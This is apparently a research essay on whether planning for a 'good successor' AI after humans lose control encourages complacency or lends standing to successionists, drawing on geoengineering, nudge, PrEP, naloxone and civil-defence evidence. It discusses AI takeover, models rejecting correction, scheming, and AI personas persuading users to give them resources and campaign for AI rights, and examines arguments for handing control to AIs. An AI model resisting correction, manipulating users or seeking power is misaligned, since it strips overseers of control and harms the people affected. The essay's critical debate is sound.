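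Citizens paid the same whether or not the policymaker had used geoengineering. In a second experiment, some citizens didn't know the range of possible odds, and others never heard of geoengineering. Everyone still paid about 50 tokens, more than the 40 each needed to pay, and those who never heard of geoengineering paid only slightly more than the rest.

However, the game tests for moral hazard only where relaxing would leave people worse off. Each citizen kept 60 tokens if all four paid their share, but could expect only 50 if they paid nothing and relied on geoengineering that worked half the time. The citizens didn't relax, but that is weak evidence about what people do when relaxing would benefit them, as it would for the developer that gains from racing and bears only a tenth of the loss.

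Among the policymakers, 99% used geoengineering when it had a 90% chance of working, but only 39% did when it had a 10% chance, although it could do no harm. Andrews and colleagues conclude that policymakers withheld it because they expected the citizens to pay less. Critics of successor planning could make the same mistake and give up something useful because they wrongly expect others to become complacent. The comparison is limited, though, because geoengineering was free in the game and successor research would cost money.

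In another game, reported in *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* (Cherry, 2022), groups with unequal stakes decided how much to spend on cutting emissions, and average spending rose when they could also deploy geoengineering. *Climate Intervention and Mitigation* (Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy, 2026) varied how well the technology worked and how certain its effects were. Having geoengineering available generally increased efforts to cut emissions, but these efforts fell significantly as the technology became more effective and more certain. Players who stood to gain most from geoengineering tended to reduce their efforts, while those it threatened increased theirs to limit its role.

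If AI follows the same pattern, today's speculative essays on good successors are fairly harmless. The danger will grow if the research succeeds, and the people who become less cautious will be those who expect to like the result.

### An easy policy that displaced a harder one

Geoengineering frightens people, which may be why it doesn't make them complacent. A cheap and pleasant measure, though, can distract from stronger policies. Behavioural scientists had argued about whether "nudges", which steer people's choices without compelling them, do this. In 2017 the economist Richard Thaler pointed out that there was no evidence that they did. *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* reports that his remark led three researchers to look for some, and that they found it in six experiments.

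Researchers tested whether people would be less likely to support a carbon tax if they could also choose a nudge that signed households up for renewable electricity unless they opted out. In the first experiment, with 201 participants, 70% supported the tax when it was the only option, but only 55% did when the nudge was also available, even though they could choose both. In a second, larger experiment, support fell by about eight points, which was not statistically significant. In a third, where the researchers emphasised what the tax would cost people, offering the nudge reduced support from 45% to 26%. A nudge to save for retirement did not have this effect, so the presence of a second policy alone does not explain the drop.

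Experience in government did little to prevent this effect. In one experiment with 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half had held a job in which they influenced policy. When the graduates considered the tax first, 76% supported it, but only 59% did after considering the nudge. Across the climate experiments, the average effect was 0.3 standard deviations, which is modest but much larger than any effect in the recent work on geoengineering.

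The researchers also found two ways to remove this effect. In their last experiment, support for the tax was 70% when people considered it first and 60% when they considered the nudge first. Support was 72% if people learned that the nudge would reduce emissions very little, and 73% if they learned that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes. Neither message made the nudge significantly less popular.

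Whether successor planning works more like geoengineering or a nudge probably depends on who is considering it. The idea of preparing for AI to take over is likely to alarm most of the public. For an official who wants to be seen to act on AI, a research grant is a cheap alternative to a halt, and a company has even more reason to prefer it. Planners could remedy this by saying plainly, whenever they describe their work, that it does nothing to stop humans from losing control.

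### HIV pills and naloxone

Doctors have faced the same objection when they made dangerous activities safer. Pre-exposure prophylaxis, or PrEP, is medication that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. Taken as prescribed, it reduces the risk of infection through sex by about 99%. Some people feared that users would stop using condoms and catch other diseases, or HIV if they forgot their pills.

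A 2016 meta-analysis by Fonner and colleagues found no sign that PrEP led to riskier sex. But much of the early evidence came from trials in which participants didn't know whether they had the drug or a placebo, so they had little reason to take more risks. In 2018 Traeger and colleagues combined 17 studies of gay and bisexual men who knew they were taking PrEP. Most of these studies found more sex without condoms. The odds of a rectal chlamydia diagnosis were 59% higher with PrEP, and those of any sexually transmitted infection were 24% higher, though chance could just about explain the second figure. Some of the rise may reflect better detection, since PrEP users are tested often.

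So people probably did take more risks, but PrEP protected them so well that they were still far less likely to get HIV. In New South Wales, Australia, new HIV diagnoses among gay and bisexual men fell by about a quarter in the year after a large PrEP programme began. People are tempted to rely on a very effective fallback, but its effectiveness also makes relying on it less harmful.

PrEP prevents infection, whereas a good successor would only make things better after the loss had happened. Naloxone is a closer comparison because it reverses an opioid overdose already under way. In 2018 the economists Jennifer Doleac and Anita Mukherjee compared American states before and after laws made naloxone easier to get. They found that the laws led to more opioid-related emergency visits and more theft, with no overall reduction in deaths. They estimated that opioid deaths in the Midwest rose by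 14%. They suggested that some people used more opioids, or stronger ones, because an overdose had become less likely to kill them.

Public health researchers objected strongly, saying that the date of a law is a poor guide to how much naloxone people have, and that fentanyl, a far more lethal opioid, was spreading through the Midwest at the same time. Emergency visits may also rise because naloxone works, since somebody who survives an overdose can go to hospital. Daniel Rees and colleagues had used a similar comparison between states and estimated that the laws cut opioid deaths by around 10%. Later research on laws that let pharmacists supply naloxone directly also found fewer deaths.

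The balance of evidence seems to favour naloxone, but economists and doctors could not agree even on the direction of the laws' effect, despite having data from fifty states that changed their laws at different times and on tens of thousands of deaths a year. Nobody will have comparable data on loss of control over AI.

### Fallout shelters and evacuation plans

Herman Kahn's 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War* is probably the best-known attempt to plan for a catastrophe that everyone wanted to prevent. Kahn was a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. He argued that a nuclear war would be terrible but that some would be much worse than others. One of his tables listed possible outcomes ranging from two million to 160 million American deaths, with estimates of how long the economy would take to recover. He thought shelters and evacuation could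 save tens of millions of people.

The book appalled many readers. The mathematician James Newman, reviewing it in *Scientific American*, called it "a moral tract on mass murder". Kahn's table ranked bad outcomes, and he complained, with some justification, that people mistook it for enthusiasm. In 1962 he published a defence of such work, *Thinking About the Unthinkable*.

But Kahn did want civil defence partly because it would make the United States more willing to fight. He reasoned that the Soviet Union would not believe an American threat to go to war over Europe if the war was certain to destroy America, and that a country able to protect its people could threaten more convincingly. Kahn and his critics therefore agreed that a better fallback would make leaders less afraid of war, but he thought this would deter Soviet aggression, while they thought it would make war more likely.

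Shelters were briefly popular. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress for $207 million for civil defence, and some families dug shelters in their gardens. Interest faded after the Cuban missile crisis and the 1963 treaty banning atmospheric nuclear tests, and the United States never built shelters for most of its population.

People had the argument again in 1982, when the Reagan administration proposed spending about $4 billion over seven years, largely on plans to move people from likely targets to the countryside if war seemed close. Critics said the roads would jam and the host towns could not feed or shelter so many people. They also feared that the Soviet Union might see an evacuation as preparation for an attack and strike first. Many cities and counties refused to take part, Congress withheld much of the money, and the government dropped the plan within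 a few years.

Britain's planning for nuclear war gave protesters something to campaign against rather than making the public complacent. When the government published *Protect and Survive*, a booklet on how to live through a nuclear attack, the historian E. P. Thompson answered it with a pamphlet called *Protest and Survive*, and membership of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament grew enormously in the following years. Opponents of solar geoengineering could use the same tactic. *Green Moral Hazards* (Wagner and Zizzamia, 2022) traces moral hazard arguments through American environmental history and advises opponents of a technological fix to use it to draw attention to the underlying problem.

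Civil defence did not obviously weaken efforts to prevent nuclear war. No nuclear war occurred, and the superpowers signed arms control treaties in 1963, 1972 and 1987. But the effect of civil defence is very hard to isolate. The same crises that made people want shelters also made governments want treaties, so the two would have tended to appear together even if shelters weakened the demand for treaties. The United States also never had a fallback good enough to make a president feel safe. Switzerland built shelter places for nearly all its residents, but it has no nuclear weapons, so we can't learn from its shelters whether a protected government takes greater risks.

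### Adapting to climate change

Many environmentalists once treated adaptation to climate change, such as building sea walls and planting drought-resistant crops, as surrender. In 1992 Al Gore described the belief that we can adapt to almost anything as "a kind of laziness". In 2007 Roger Pielke and three colleagues called in *Nature* for an end to what they described as a taboo on adaptation. They pointed out that some warming was already unavoidable and that emissions cuts would take decades to reduce the damage. Much of the harm from storms and floods also came from poverty and from building in dangerous places, which cutting emissions would not change.

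Supporters of climate adaptation largely won the argument. In 2010 governments agreed on an international framework for adaptation, and in 2015 the Paris Agreement set a goal for adaptation alongside its limits on warming. Al Gore later said he had been wrong to think of adaptation as a distraction. Few climate campaigners now say that a city that builds a flood barrier is giving up on limiting warming.

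Emissions trends since 2007 don't show how adaptation affected emissions. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are still roughly a fifth higher than in 2007, but they have grown more slowly since adaptation became respectable than in the years before, and have fallen in Europe and the United States. China's economy, the financial crisis, cheap natural gas and a huge fall in the price of solar panels all affected emissions in the same period. Governments that worry most about the climate also tend to spend more on both adaptation and emissions cuts, so the two can increase together even if each takes some support away from the other. SRM360's *Mitigation displacement*, which reviews this debate, lists how far adaptation policies have delayed emissions cuts as an open question.

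The climate movement's history shows that a movement can stop treating preparation as betrayal without giving up on prevention. This was easier because climate change can be more or less severe. A city can build a wall against half a metre of sea-level rise and still campaign to prevent a second half-metre, and its residents see why they should each time it floods. Losing control of the whole future to AI is different, because nobody will experience a small, recoverable version of it and then decide to prevent the rest.

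### How far the evidence carries over to AI

Most of these experiments measured the average reaction of ordinary people, but a few presidents, officials and company heads will decide whether to halt AI development. An average over thousands of people is weak evidence about how any one of them will react. Merk warned that policymakers might still do less about emissions even though individuals did not. Of all the participants in these studies, the policy graduates who abandoned the carbon tax were the most like real decision-makers, and they were about as easily distracted as everyone else.

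The public's reaction still matters, since leaders respond to it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to agree to a moratorium on superintelligence, and considers how bad they believe losing control would be. It cites 2023 polling in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, and about 60% supported a six-month pause. The most worried Germans reacted to spraying particles by wanting more done to avoid it, and people who already fear AI seem likely to react to successor planning in the same way. An executive who admires his company's model is more like the players who expected to gain from geoengineering, and he has far more influence than the public over whether the company stops.

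Loss of control is also permanent. Someone on PrEP who catches chlamydia can go back to using condoms, and a state can amend a naloxone law that turns out badly. People who relied too much on a good successor could not correct their mistake. This should make sensible decision-makers more careful, but the others could not learn caution from experience. No experiment can reproduce a permanent loss of control, and participants in these games and surveys could lose at most a few dollars or euros.

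PrEP users relax their precautions because the pill protects them from HIV, and Kahn expected presidents to be bolder because shelters would protect their voters. But the benefits of a good AI successor would go largely to beings who do not yet exist, so the evidence on risk compensation probably overstates how much successor planning would embolden a self-interested leader.

The participants who turned against the carbon tax in the nudge experiments were no safer from climate change than before, and the effect didn't depend on their feeling protected. They had just found something easier to support. A government that doesn't want to halt AI development could likewise support successor research instead. Since a nudge about pensions didn't change support for the carbon tax, the risk is probably greatest when successor research appears to address the same problem as a halt. A company that lists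 successor research under "preventing loss of control" therefore invites this substitution more than one that lists it under "if prevention fails."

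## Whether it lends respectability to those who want AI to replace humanity

Research on good successors could also help people who would be glad to see AI take over. If philosophers and AI companies seriously study which machines would deserve the future, the idea that some machine deserves it more than we do may start to sound reasonable. Some critics fear that this respectability will make loss of control more likely, even if every researcher involved dreads that outcome.

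### Successionists and accelerationists

Successionists would welcome AI replacing humanity, whereas accelerationists want AI development to go as fast as possible. Some people hold both views, but neither requires the other. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wants much faster progress, yet he writes in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that humans will always be "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology". A successionist could want AI to replace humanity only after centuries of preparation.

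In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit quotes advocates of both views. One of the earliest is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who was calling intelligent machines our "mind children" in the 1980s. Moravec is less alarmed than many people because he expects these machines to be "ourselves in more potent form". He offers this as a prediction, not as a test that a machine might fail, so almost anything we build could count as our progeny, including the automated PepsiCo in Christiano's warning against this way of thinking.

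Richard Sutton also compares AIs to children. "We don't treat our children as machines that must be controlled," he says in another of Kulveit's quotations. For a 2025 essay in the *Wall Street Journal*, David A. Price asked him whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity. Sutton answered, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA", according to the extract in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. He does say that we guide and teach our children, which leaves some room for successor planning, but in these remarks he names nothing an AI must have to deserve power.

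Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, sets more demanding terms. He promotes a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to replace us. In a talk that Sigal Samuel heard and described in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it for now. He thinks that if an AI could carry the flame much further, and have experiences better than any of ours, we should let it. A system that felt nothing would presumably fail this test, however powerful it was.

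Faggella's question is close to Christiano's, but his attitude to humanity is very different. Christiano would strongly prefer an aligned AI even to a successor that was probably good. Faggella thinks it would be silly to try to preserve our species as it is. In a tweet that Kulveit quotes, he wrote, "if it's dumb apes forever thats a dumbass ending for earth life".

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in 2022 with the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posts online as Beff Jezos. Its principles start from a theory in physics that matter tends to organise itself in ways that capture more energy from its surroundings, and one of the movement's goals is to speed this process up. Verdon writes that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so it is comfortable with AI succeeding humanity. But the goal of capturing more energy sets no moral condition on what succeeds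 us. The theory describes which arrangements of matter tend to spread, not whether they are good, and a paperclip maximiser that spread through the galaxy would capture an enormous amount of energy.

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all human labour. In *The future of AI is already written*, they claim that people can decide only whether to "hasten this technological revolution ourselves" or leave somebody else to begin it. This argument from inevitability supports acceleration. It assumes that refusing to build AI achieves nothing, but it doesn't need to assume that replacing humanity would be good. It also sets no condition on the AI, since on this view nobody could enforce one by refusing to build it.

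Of these advocates, only Faggella describes a standard that a powerful AI could clearly fail.

### From shared vocabulary to loss of control

The charge that successor planning helps successionists has four premises:

1. Successor planning uses much of the vocabulary of successionism and many of its arguments.
2. Audiences drop the "if" in "if humans lose control", and hear a case for replacement.
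3. Successionists gain standing as a result, above all inside AI companies.
4. Their standing makes loss of control more likely.

Planners and successionists both write about successors and descendants, ask whether machines could be conscious, and deny that a future must contain humans to have value. But successionists didn't get these ideas from planners. Moravec wrote about mind children three decades before Christiano's essay, and in 2015 Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for not wanting digital minds to take over. Successionism would exist even if nobody had planned for a good successor, so the charge must be that planning makes it more respectable.

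There is some evidence that audiences overlook the conditions attached to proposals for AI successors. Lavazza and Vilaça's proposal was for an unavoidable extinction, but Vilaça complained that Émile P. Torres read it as something more sinister. A larger but less direct case arose in November 2026, when Axios published a report about Anthropic based on unnamed sources. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios reported that some employees believed humans will and should safely hand over authority to superintelligent AI instead of fighting to keep it. Axios wrote of surrendering "some decision-making power", and critics warned of a slippery slope towards losing free will. Within about a day, Dario Amodei denied wanting people to "surrender human free will", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’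 free will to AI*.

Amodei complained that the report confused AI governing the world with AI doing particular jobs, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Some of his own remarks had made the confusion easier. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would be "ordering humans or other AI systems around", a forecast that a rival could easily present as a wish. The episode suggests that the public will blur fine distinctions about who should be in charge. It is weaker evidence about successor planning, because the people involved were discussing AI that humans choose to trust, not AI that has escaped their control.

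#### Standing inside AI companies

The best evidence for the third premise is Samuel's account of an invitation-only symposium on the worthy successor, which Faggella organised at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, along with staff from think tanks that help shape American AI policy. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from one of the major AI companies told Samuel that "on the cosmic level" he was "okay with" humans not surviving, because he thought the human spirit would live on in AIs, which learn from human text.

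Samuel concludes that successionism is not a fringe view. Her evidence shows that it has reached the companies, but not how many people there hold it. Not everyone who attended agreed with it, since one speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, argued that AI should be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella told him that he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". The organisers also let Samuel name only the keynote speakers, because they knew the view was taboo. Attendees would hardly have needed that protection if they had thought the view respectable.

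Press coverage of Price's essay exaggerated in a different way. Landymore's article is titled *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, but it reports that some leading figures in the industry are fairly relaxed about human extinction, which is not the same as hoping for it. Sutton was also open about his opinion.

Successionism seems to have become less respectable in public during 2026. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that curing cancer in exchange for all human control would be "a terrible sales pitch". In 2017 Altman had written that we would be "the first species ever to design our own descendants", as quoted in The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, though he was recommending that humans merge with machines to avoid fading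 away. By May 2026 he was promising tools for people and "not entities to replace them".

These statements are easy to make, however. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that most AI companies have no plan for keeping humans in charge of superintelligent systems. The only way he knows to avoid handing over control, without doing something at least as bad, is not to build such systems. If he is right, a company can sincerely denounce successionism while working towards much the same result. Mowshowitz also quotes roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, who thinks that organisations hand over more and more of themselves to AI, whatever their original goals, because those that do so succeed. If so, the pursuit of profit would lead companies to hand over control even if they employed no successionists.

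Employees' beliefs could still matter at the margin. In *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, a June 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, the writer Jasmine Sun argues that so few people can build frontier AI that their personal beliefs have unusual influence. She also thinks it's hard to advance safety policy when prominent people can't agree that humans should stay in control, and she reports that "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. An engineer who finds a sign that a model is trying to escape has one less reason to raise the alarm and delay the launch if he thinks AI ought to inherit the world anyway.

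How much this matters depends on which kind of successionist the engineer is. A follower of Faggella should be appalled if an unconscious system, or one that nobody had examined, took over, but someone persuaded by Verdon's e/acc might not be. Successor planning that spread Faggella's version of successionism at the expense of Verdon's could make such engineers more careful, although it would be safer if they were not successionists at all.

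Outside the companies, successionism may make a halt more likely. Samuel expects the average person to find the symposium's ideas repugnant, and according to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic's rivals worry privately that talk of ceding control feeds political opposition to the industry. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that when Wang warned about a handover, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She was reacting to a warning, but an endorsement would probably have made her angrier. The fourth premise is therefore plausible for AI developers but doubtful for the voters who could stop them.

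No press account or study seems to show that successor planning gave successionists their standing. Samuel traces their rise to Page, e/acc and investors, who had money and large audiences. A philosophy paper about imitation robots can't have added much to that. An official programme at a leading AI company might add more, since a successionist working there could say the company already takes the question seriously.

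### Why successionism might spread

Kulveit argues that successionism spreads because it is comforting, and sets aside whether it is true. He thinks ideas often catch on because they relieve cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that don't fit together. People who build advanced AI have a lot of this discomfort. Most of them know the argument that much more powerful minds would probably not stay under human control, and most want to be good people, yet their work makes AI more powerful.

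Kulveit describes four other sources of discomfort. It is sad to think that machines will outdo everything humans are proud of, and frightening to think that everyone might die. People want to be on the winning side of history. They have also learned from the last few centuries that technology generally makes life better, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI might kill everyone. He expects the pressure to be strongest among people who are socially close to AI development, and to grow as powerful AI gets nearer.

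Successionism relieves all of this discomfort at once. If AI is our rightful heir, the engineer is a hero, he is on the right side of history, and the future will be good. Other beliefs can also relieve the discomfort, such as "the risk is not that high" or "it's better if the good guys develop AGI", and Kulveit thinks these are more common.

Kulveit argues that successionists rarely invent new ideas because they can assemble their view from old ones. Misanthropy, and guilt about how humans have treated animals and the environment, make our replacement seem less of a loss. Successionists can borrow from campaigns against racism and speciesism to present loyalty to humans as bigotry. They can take the comparison of AIs to children from Moravec and Sutton, and the claim to know where history is going from Marxists and many others. Kulveit also finds echoes of the Italian Futurists, who celebrated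 speed and the victory of the strong, and he notes that Andreessen's manifesto paraphrases theirs. But Andreessen insists on human mastery in the passage Kulveit quotes, so the passage is better evidence of where accelerationists get their style than of successionism.

AI systems may spread these ideas too. Chatbots that claim to be conscious can get money and protection from their users, so personas that make such claims tend to survive. Companies create the opposite pressure by training their models to seem harmless and content. Kulveit does not know which pressure will be stronger, but he expects talk of AI consciousness and rights to spread.

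#### The motte and the bailey

The part of Kulveit's essay most relevant to successor planning is a short remark that successionists use a motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone advances a claim that is hard to defend and retreats to a safer one when challenged. The hard-to-defend claim, or bailey, is that the successions we are likely to get if we do nothing to prevent them are good. The safer claim, or motte, is that some form of succession might one day happen and be desirable.

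By this analogy, successor planners have been strengthening the tower. Christiano uses his thought experiment about simulated civilisations to argue that some unaligned AIs would be good successors. A successionist could borrow that argument when challenged, then go back to praising whatever the AI companies are building. This seems the most persuasive form of the respectability charge, because it doesn't require anyone to misread Christiano.

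Lending successionists some respectability is also very hard to avoid. Kulveit calls successionism "false and dangerous", but he grants that a wiser humanity might one day choose some kind of handover. A commenter objected that this concedes too much, because successionists will say that is all they ever meant. If so, even Kulveit is helping them. To give them no help at all, people would have to insist that no AI could ever be a good successor, and they would be easy to embarrass because nobody knows this to be true.

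#### Objections to Kulveit's explanation

Some of Kulveit's readers pointed out that a comforting belief can still be true. He never claimed that explaining successionism refutes it, and he put some direct arguments against it in an appendix. One is that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists could get their way only by force or trickery. But a reader who already finds successionism repellent may take his psychological explanation as a refutation. One commenter suggested that many successionists have reasoned about value and consciousness and reached a different conclusion. Kulveit doubts this because, he says, almost no philosophers endorse the kinds of successionism he describes, and these subjects are so difficult that an undisciplined thinker can find a profound-sounding argument for nearly anything.

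Others noticed that the same story could explain belief in AI risk. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that part of its appeal is the feeling of knowing an enormously important secret. Another reader wondered whether he found near-certainty of doom comforting, since further bad news would hardly hurt and he could stop worrying that his own efforts might decide the outcome. Kulveit agreed that belief in AI risk was also a strange and interesting case, and said he had similar concerns about it.

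His explanation applies even better to successor planning. A deep pessimist who works on good successors gets something heroic to do and some hope for the future, without having to stop anyone from building AI. An engineer at an AI company gets the same comfort and can keep his job. This gives planners a reason to distrust their own enthusiasm, though it doesn't show that the work is mistaken. The explanation also suggests a harm that the four premises leave out. Discomfort may lead some engineers to resign or demand a halt, and successor planning could relieve that discomfort even in people who never become successionists.

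Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI, objected that it was bad form for Kulveit to psychologise his opponents before answering their arguments. He saw the essay as a new weapon in a contest between believers in AI safety and accelerationists, more sophisticated than calling people neurotic but of the same kind. He would have preferred three separate pieces: a neutral one on how systems of ideas spread, one against successionism, and one applying the first to the second. Kulveit replied that readers tend to miss the point of an abstract theory without an example, but agreed that he could have used several.

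The comments soon gave Ngo's worry some support. One reader turned Kulveit's arguments into slogans, including "AI Replacement is Literally Fascism", then read Ngo's objection and felt bad about having supplied ammunition. Others thought they needed slogans like these. If the dispute becomes an exchange of slogans, it will probably harm people who plan for AI successors, among others, because a slogan is too short to explain the difference between ranking successors and welcoming them.

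### Strict standards and silence

Planners can reply that a strict standard for successors is the best argument against welcoming whichever AI arrives. Christiano would hand over the world only to an AI whose future was worth more than 0.9 times that of an aligned AI. Ryan Greenblatt's and Barnett's guesses for unaligned AI were all 0.3 or less. Anyone who accepts both the test and these estimates has to oppose a takeover by unaligned AI. Planners can therefore ask a successionist who moves from theory to advocacy to show that the AI now in training would pass the test.

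Kulveit's own complaint supports this reply. He observes that successionists typically avoid hard questions, such as what would make an AI morally valuable, who has the right to decide, and whether replacement should go ahead if the people alive now refuse. Successor planning is mostly an attempt to answer the first question. It deals much less with the other two, and a planner who ignored them would leave out the objection most people would raise first.

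A standard for worthy successors is only useful if somebody independent applies it. Otherwise, a company could publish a list of virtues, test its own model against them and announce that it had built a worthy successor, and the model might help to persuade people. Kulveit warns against confusing progress in persuasion with progress in moral philosophy. He notes that some personas of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, had already persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights. Few people would want GPT-4o to run the future. A test based on how sympathetic an AI seemed would therefore favour persuasive AIs, including ones that people should not trust.

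Planners also argue that if they kept quiet, only successionists would discuss which AIs should inherit the world. This is at least partly true. Faggella held his symposium without their help, and Samuel, who dislikes successionism, thinks that nobody can ignore the question it raises about what we want to become. One of Kulveit's commenters allowed that silence might work if successionism stayed distasteful enough, but wouldn't rely on that while large podcasts were giving it a platform. But critics can also discuss the question in public and argue that humans should keep control, as Samuel and Kulveit both do, without building a research programme around AI successors. The risk of leaving the discussion to successionists justifies some public work on what a good successor would need, but it is a poor reason for an AI company to set up a department for it.

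### A proposal to hand over control deliberately

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) is a harder test of the planners' reply, because it sets strict conditions but still argues that humanity should eventually give most high-stakes decisions to AIs that think carefully about ethics and change their minds. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous philosophy blogger, wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Forethought published it as a personal guest post.

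Under the proposal, humans would survive and might keep the solar system for themselves, but they would voluntarily and permanently give AIs control over the course of the future. Bentham's Bulldog distinguishes this recommendation from the weaker claim that if a handover is going to happen, it should be to reflective AIs. Successor planning depends only on the weaker claim.

The main argument is that AIs could be more virtuous than people, cleverer, and quick enough to manage a world that is changing very fast. Humans have a long record of terrible moral errors, and almost all future beings may be digital minds whose interests human voters would neglect. Before any handover, Bentham's Bulldog wants six conditions met:

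- strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly scheming
- real skill at philosophy, which professional philosophers could help to judge
- willingness to revise their values and not lock them in
- stable and consistent preferences
- enough intelligence for the decisions in question
- a good record in lower-stakes work, such as running a company

These conditions impose some limits. Bentham's Bulldog says that current AIs fail the fourth, and that giving control to a misaligned AI would be extremely bad. The essay also addresses the questions Kulveit accuses successionists of avoiding, suggesting that AIs could gain influence through political rights or negotiated deals, and that an international project could build the systems that would take charge.

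Elsewhere, though, the conditions are weaker than they look. Bentham's Bulldog writes that we shouldn't hand over until we have solved alignment "or unless the alternative is worse", and is also wary of near-term actions to prevent a handover because they make one less likely ever to happen. Those actions could well include a halt.

Under the essay's estimates, the exception could allow giving control to an AI that would very likely create a worthless world. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world run on a good compromise between moral theories would be less than 10% as valuable as the best possible world, and that the world we'd get if humans stayed in charge would be less than 10% as valuable as that compromise. If the best world is worth 1, permanent human control is therefore worth less than 0.01. An AI with a 2% chance of creating the best world and a 98% chance of creating a worthless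 one would have an expected value of 0.02, more than twice as much.

Bentham's Bulldog doesn't recommend this gamble and would rather wait for an AI that meets the conditions. A failed AI might also create vast suffering, which would make the gamble much worse. But if people seemed likely to refuse a handover forever, there would be no later handover to wait for, and on these figures almost any AI with a slim chance of greatness would be better than leaving humans in charge. Christiano's standard is strict because he compares successors with a human future that he values highly. Planners who think humans will waste nearly all of the future's value have very little reason to enforce their conditions, however many they set.

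The low estimate of human control rests partly on MacAskill's *Better Futures*, which Bentham's Bulldog cites for the claim that much of the future's expected value lies in worlds close to the best. MacAskill treats a misaligned takeover as nearly worthless, so he was not arguing for one. Even so, this is the clearest example of what critics fear, because careful research on how good the future could be became a premise in an argument for giving up control. Bentham's Bulldog also advises companies to write commitments to the true moral theory into the documents that shape their models' values, and praises Anthropic's wording. His essay's title requires only that the AIs be morally reflective, and the condition that they first be "aligned, coherent, and well-tested" does not appear until the subtitle.

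Bentham's Bulldog compares the proposal to representative democracy, in which voters also hand power to others. But voters can remove their representatives, whereas humans would soon be a tiny minority among digital minds with the vote and could remove nobody. Amodei, answering Axios, said that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI", however good the AI's decisions might be. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* replies that a truly democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such AI at all. People planning for AI successors could reasonably put that question first among their own criteria. An AI that took power without asking would then fail at least one test of a worthy successor, even if it governed well.

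## Whether it is ordinary prudence for deep pessimists

Deep pessimists expect AI systems to take power without human consent, and many would defend successor planning as ordinary prudence. A mother with a dangerous illness may name a guardian for her children, and nobody concludes that she has given up on her treatment. She would much rather live, but if she dies, her children will be better off with a guardian she chose.

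The comparison to a seriously ill mother naming a guardian for her child is incomplete, because successor planning would take years of skilled work and might weaken the effort to keep control of AI. Naming a guardian takes an afternoon and doesn't make the mother's doctors try less hard.

### The argument and its premises

The prudential argument has five premises:

1. A halt is unlikely, even if the people who want one do everything they can.
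2. Without a halt, humanity will probably lose control of AI.
3. Some ways of losing control are much better than others.
4. Work done beforehand can affect which of them happens.
5. This work does little harm to prevention.

If all five are true, at least a few people should be planning for successors now.

Nobody has yet seen what a full effort would achieve, which is a problem for the first premise. Even MIRI, which is as pessimistic as anyone, spent most of the previous decade on technical research, and it expected policy and communications to take priority only in a later strategy update (MIRI 2024). A planner can reply that the premise requires success to be unlikely, not impossible. Someone who gives an all-out campaign a 20% chance of success still has to prepare for the 80% chance that it fails, and a halt could also collapse after a few years.

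Many AI researchers would reject the second premise. In the survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, just over half of respondents put the chance that people's inability to control AI would lead to extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. Almost half put it lower, and even 10% is far below "probably". Planning can still be worthwhile at a 10% risk, but by the break-even formula, a less pessimistic planner depends more on the fifth premise.

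A universe full of suffering would be worse than an empty one, even if a critic of the third premise is right that almost any takeover would be worthless and that it hardly matters whether the AI makes paperclips or staples. Another critic may care mainly about whether her friends and family survive, and think comparisons between distant futures are irrelevant. She still has a reason to prefer some takeovers, because some AI systems might leave the people now alive in peace and others might kill them.

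The fourth premise seems the most doubtful, because training that failed to keep an AI under control may also have failed to give it good values. Davidson answered that developers might fail to control an AI and still succeed in giving it good values.

The strength of this answer depends on whether models that reject correction also tend to have bad values. Suppose 90% of a company's models accept correction and 80% of all its models have good values. If the two traits are unrelated, 80% of the models that reject correction will have good values. But a single flaw in the training could cause both failures. If 8% of all models fail in both ways, only 2% reject correction and have good values, which is a fifth of those that reject correction. The share could be lower still among models that actually seize power, because a model with bad values may be more likely to try. Nobody knows which case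 is closer to the truth, and finding out would be a sensible early project for successor planners.

### Whether everything else can wait

Some campaigners for a moratorium object to the fifth premise. They say that anyone who thinks the danger is great and near should put all their effort into securing a halt, and settle everything else once the world has more time.

In one online exchange about this, a defender of wider preparation pointed out that a car crash on the way to a wedding would ruin all the other arrangements, yet no couple spends nearly the whole budget on car safety. The campaigner replied that crashes are rare. He changed the example so that one of the couple was about to join a mission to Mars that half the engineers on the guest list thought would be a death trap, and said the couple should spend the wedding money on stopping the launch.

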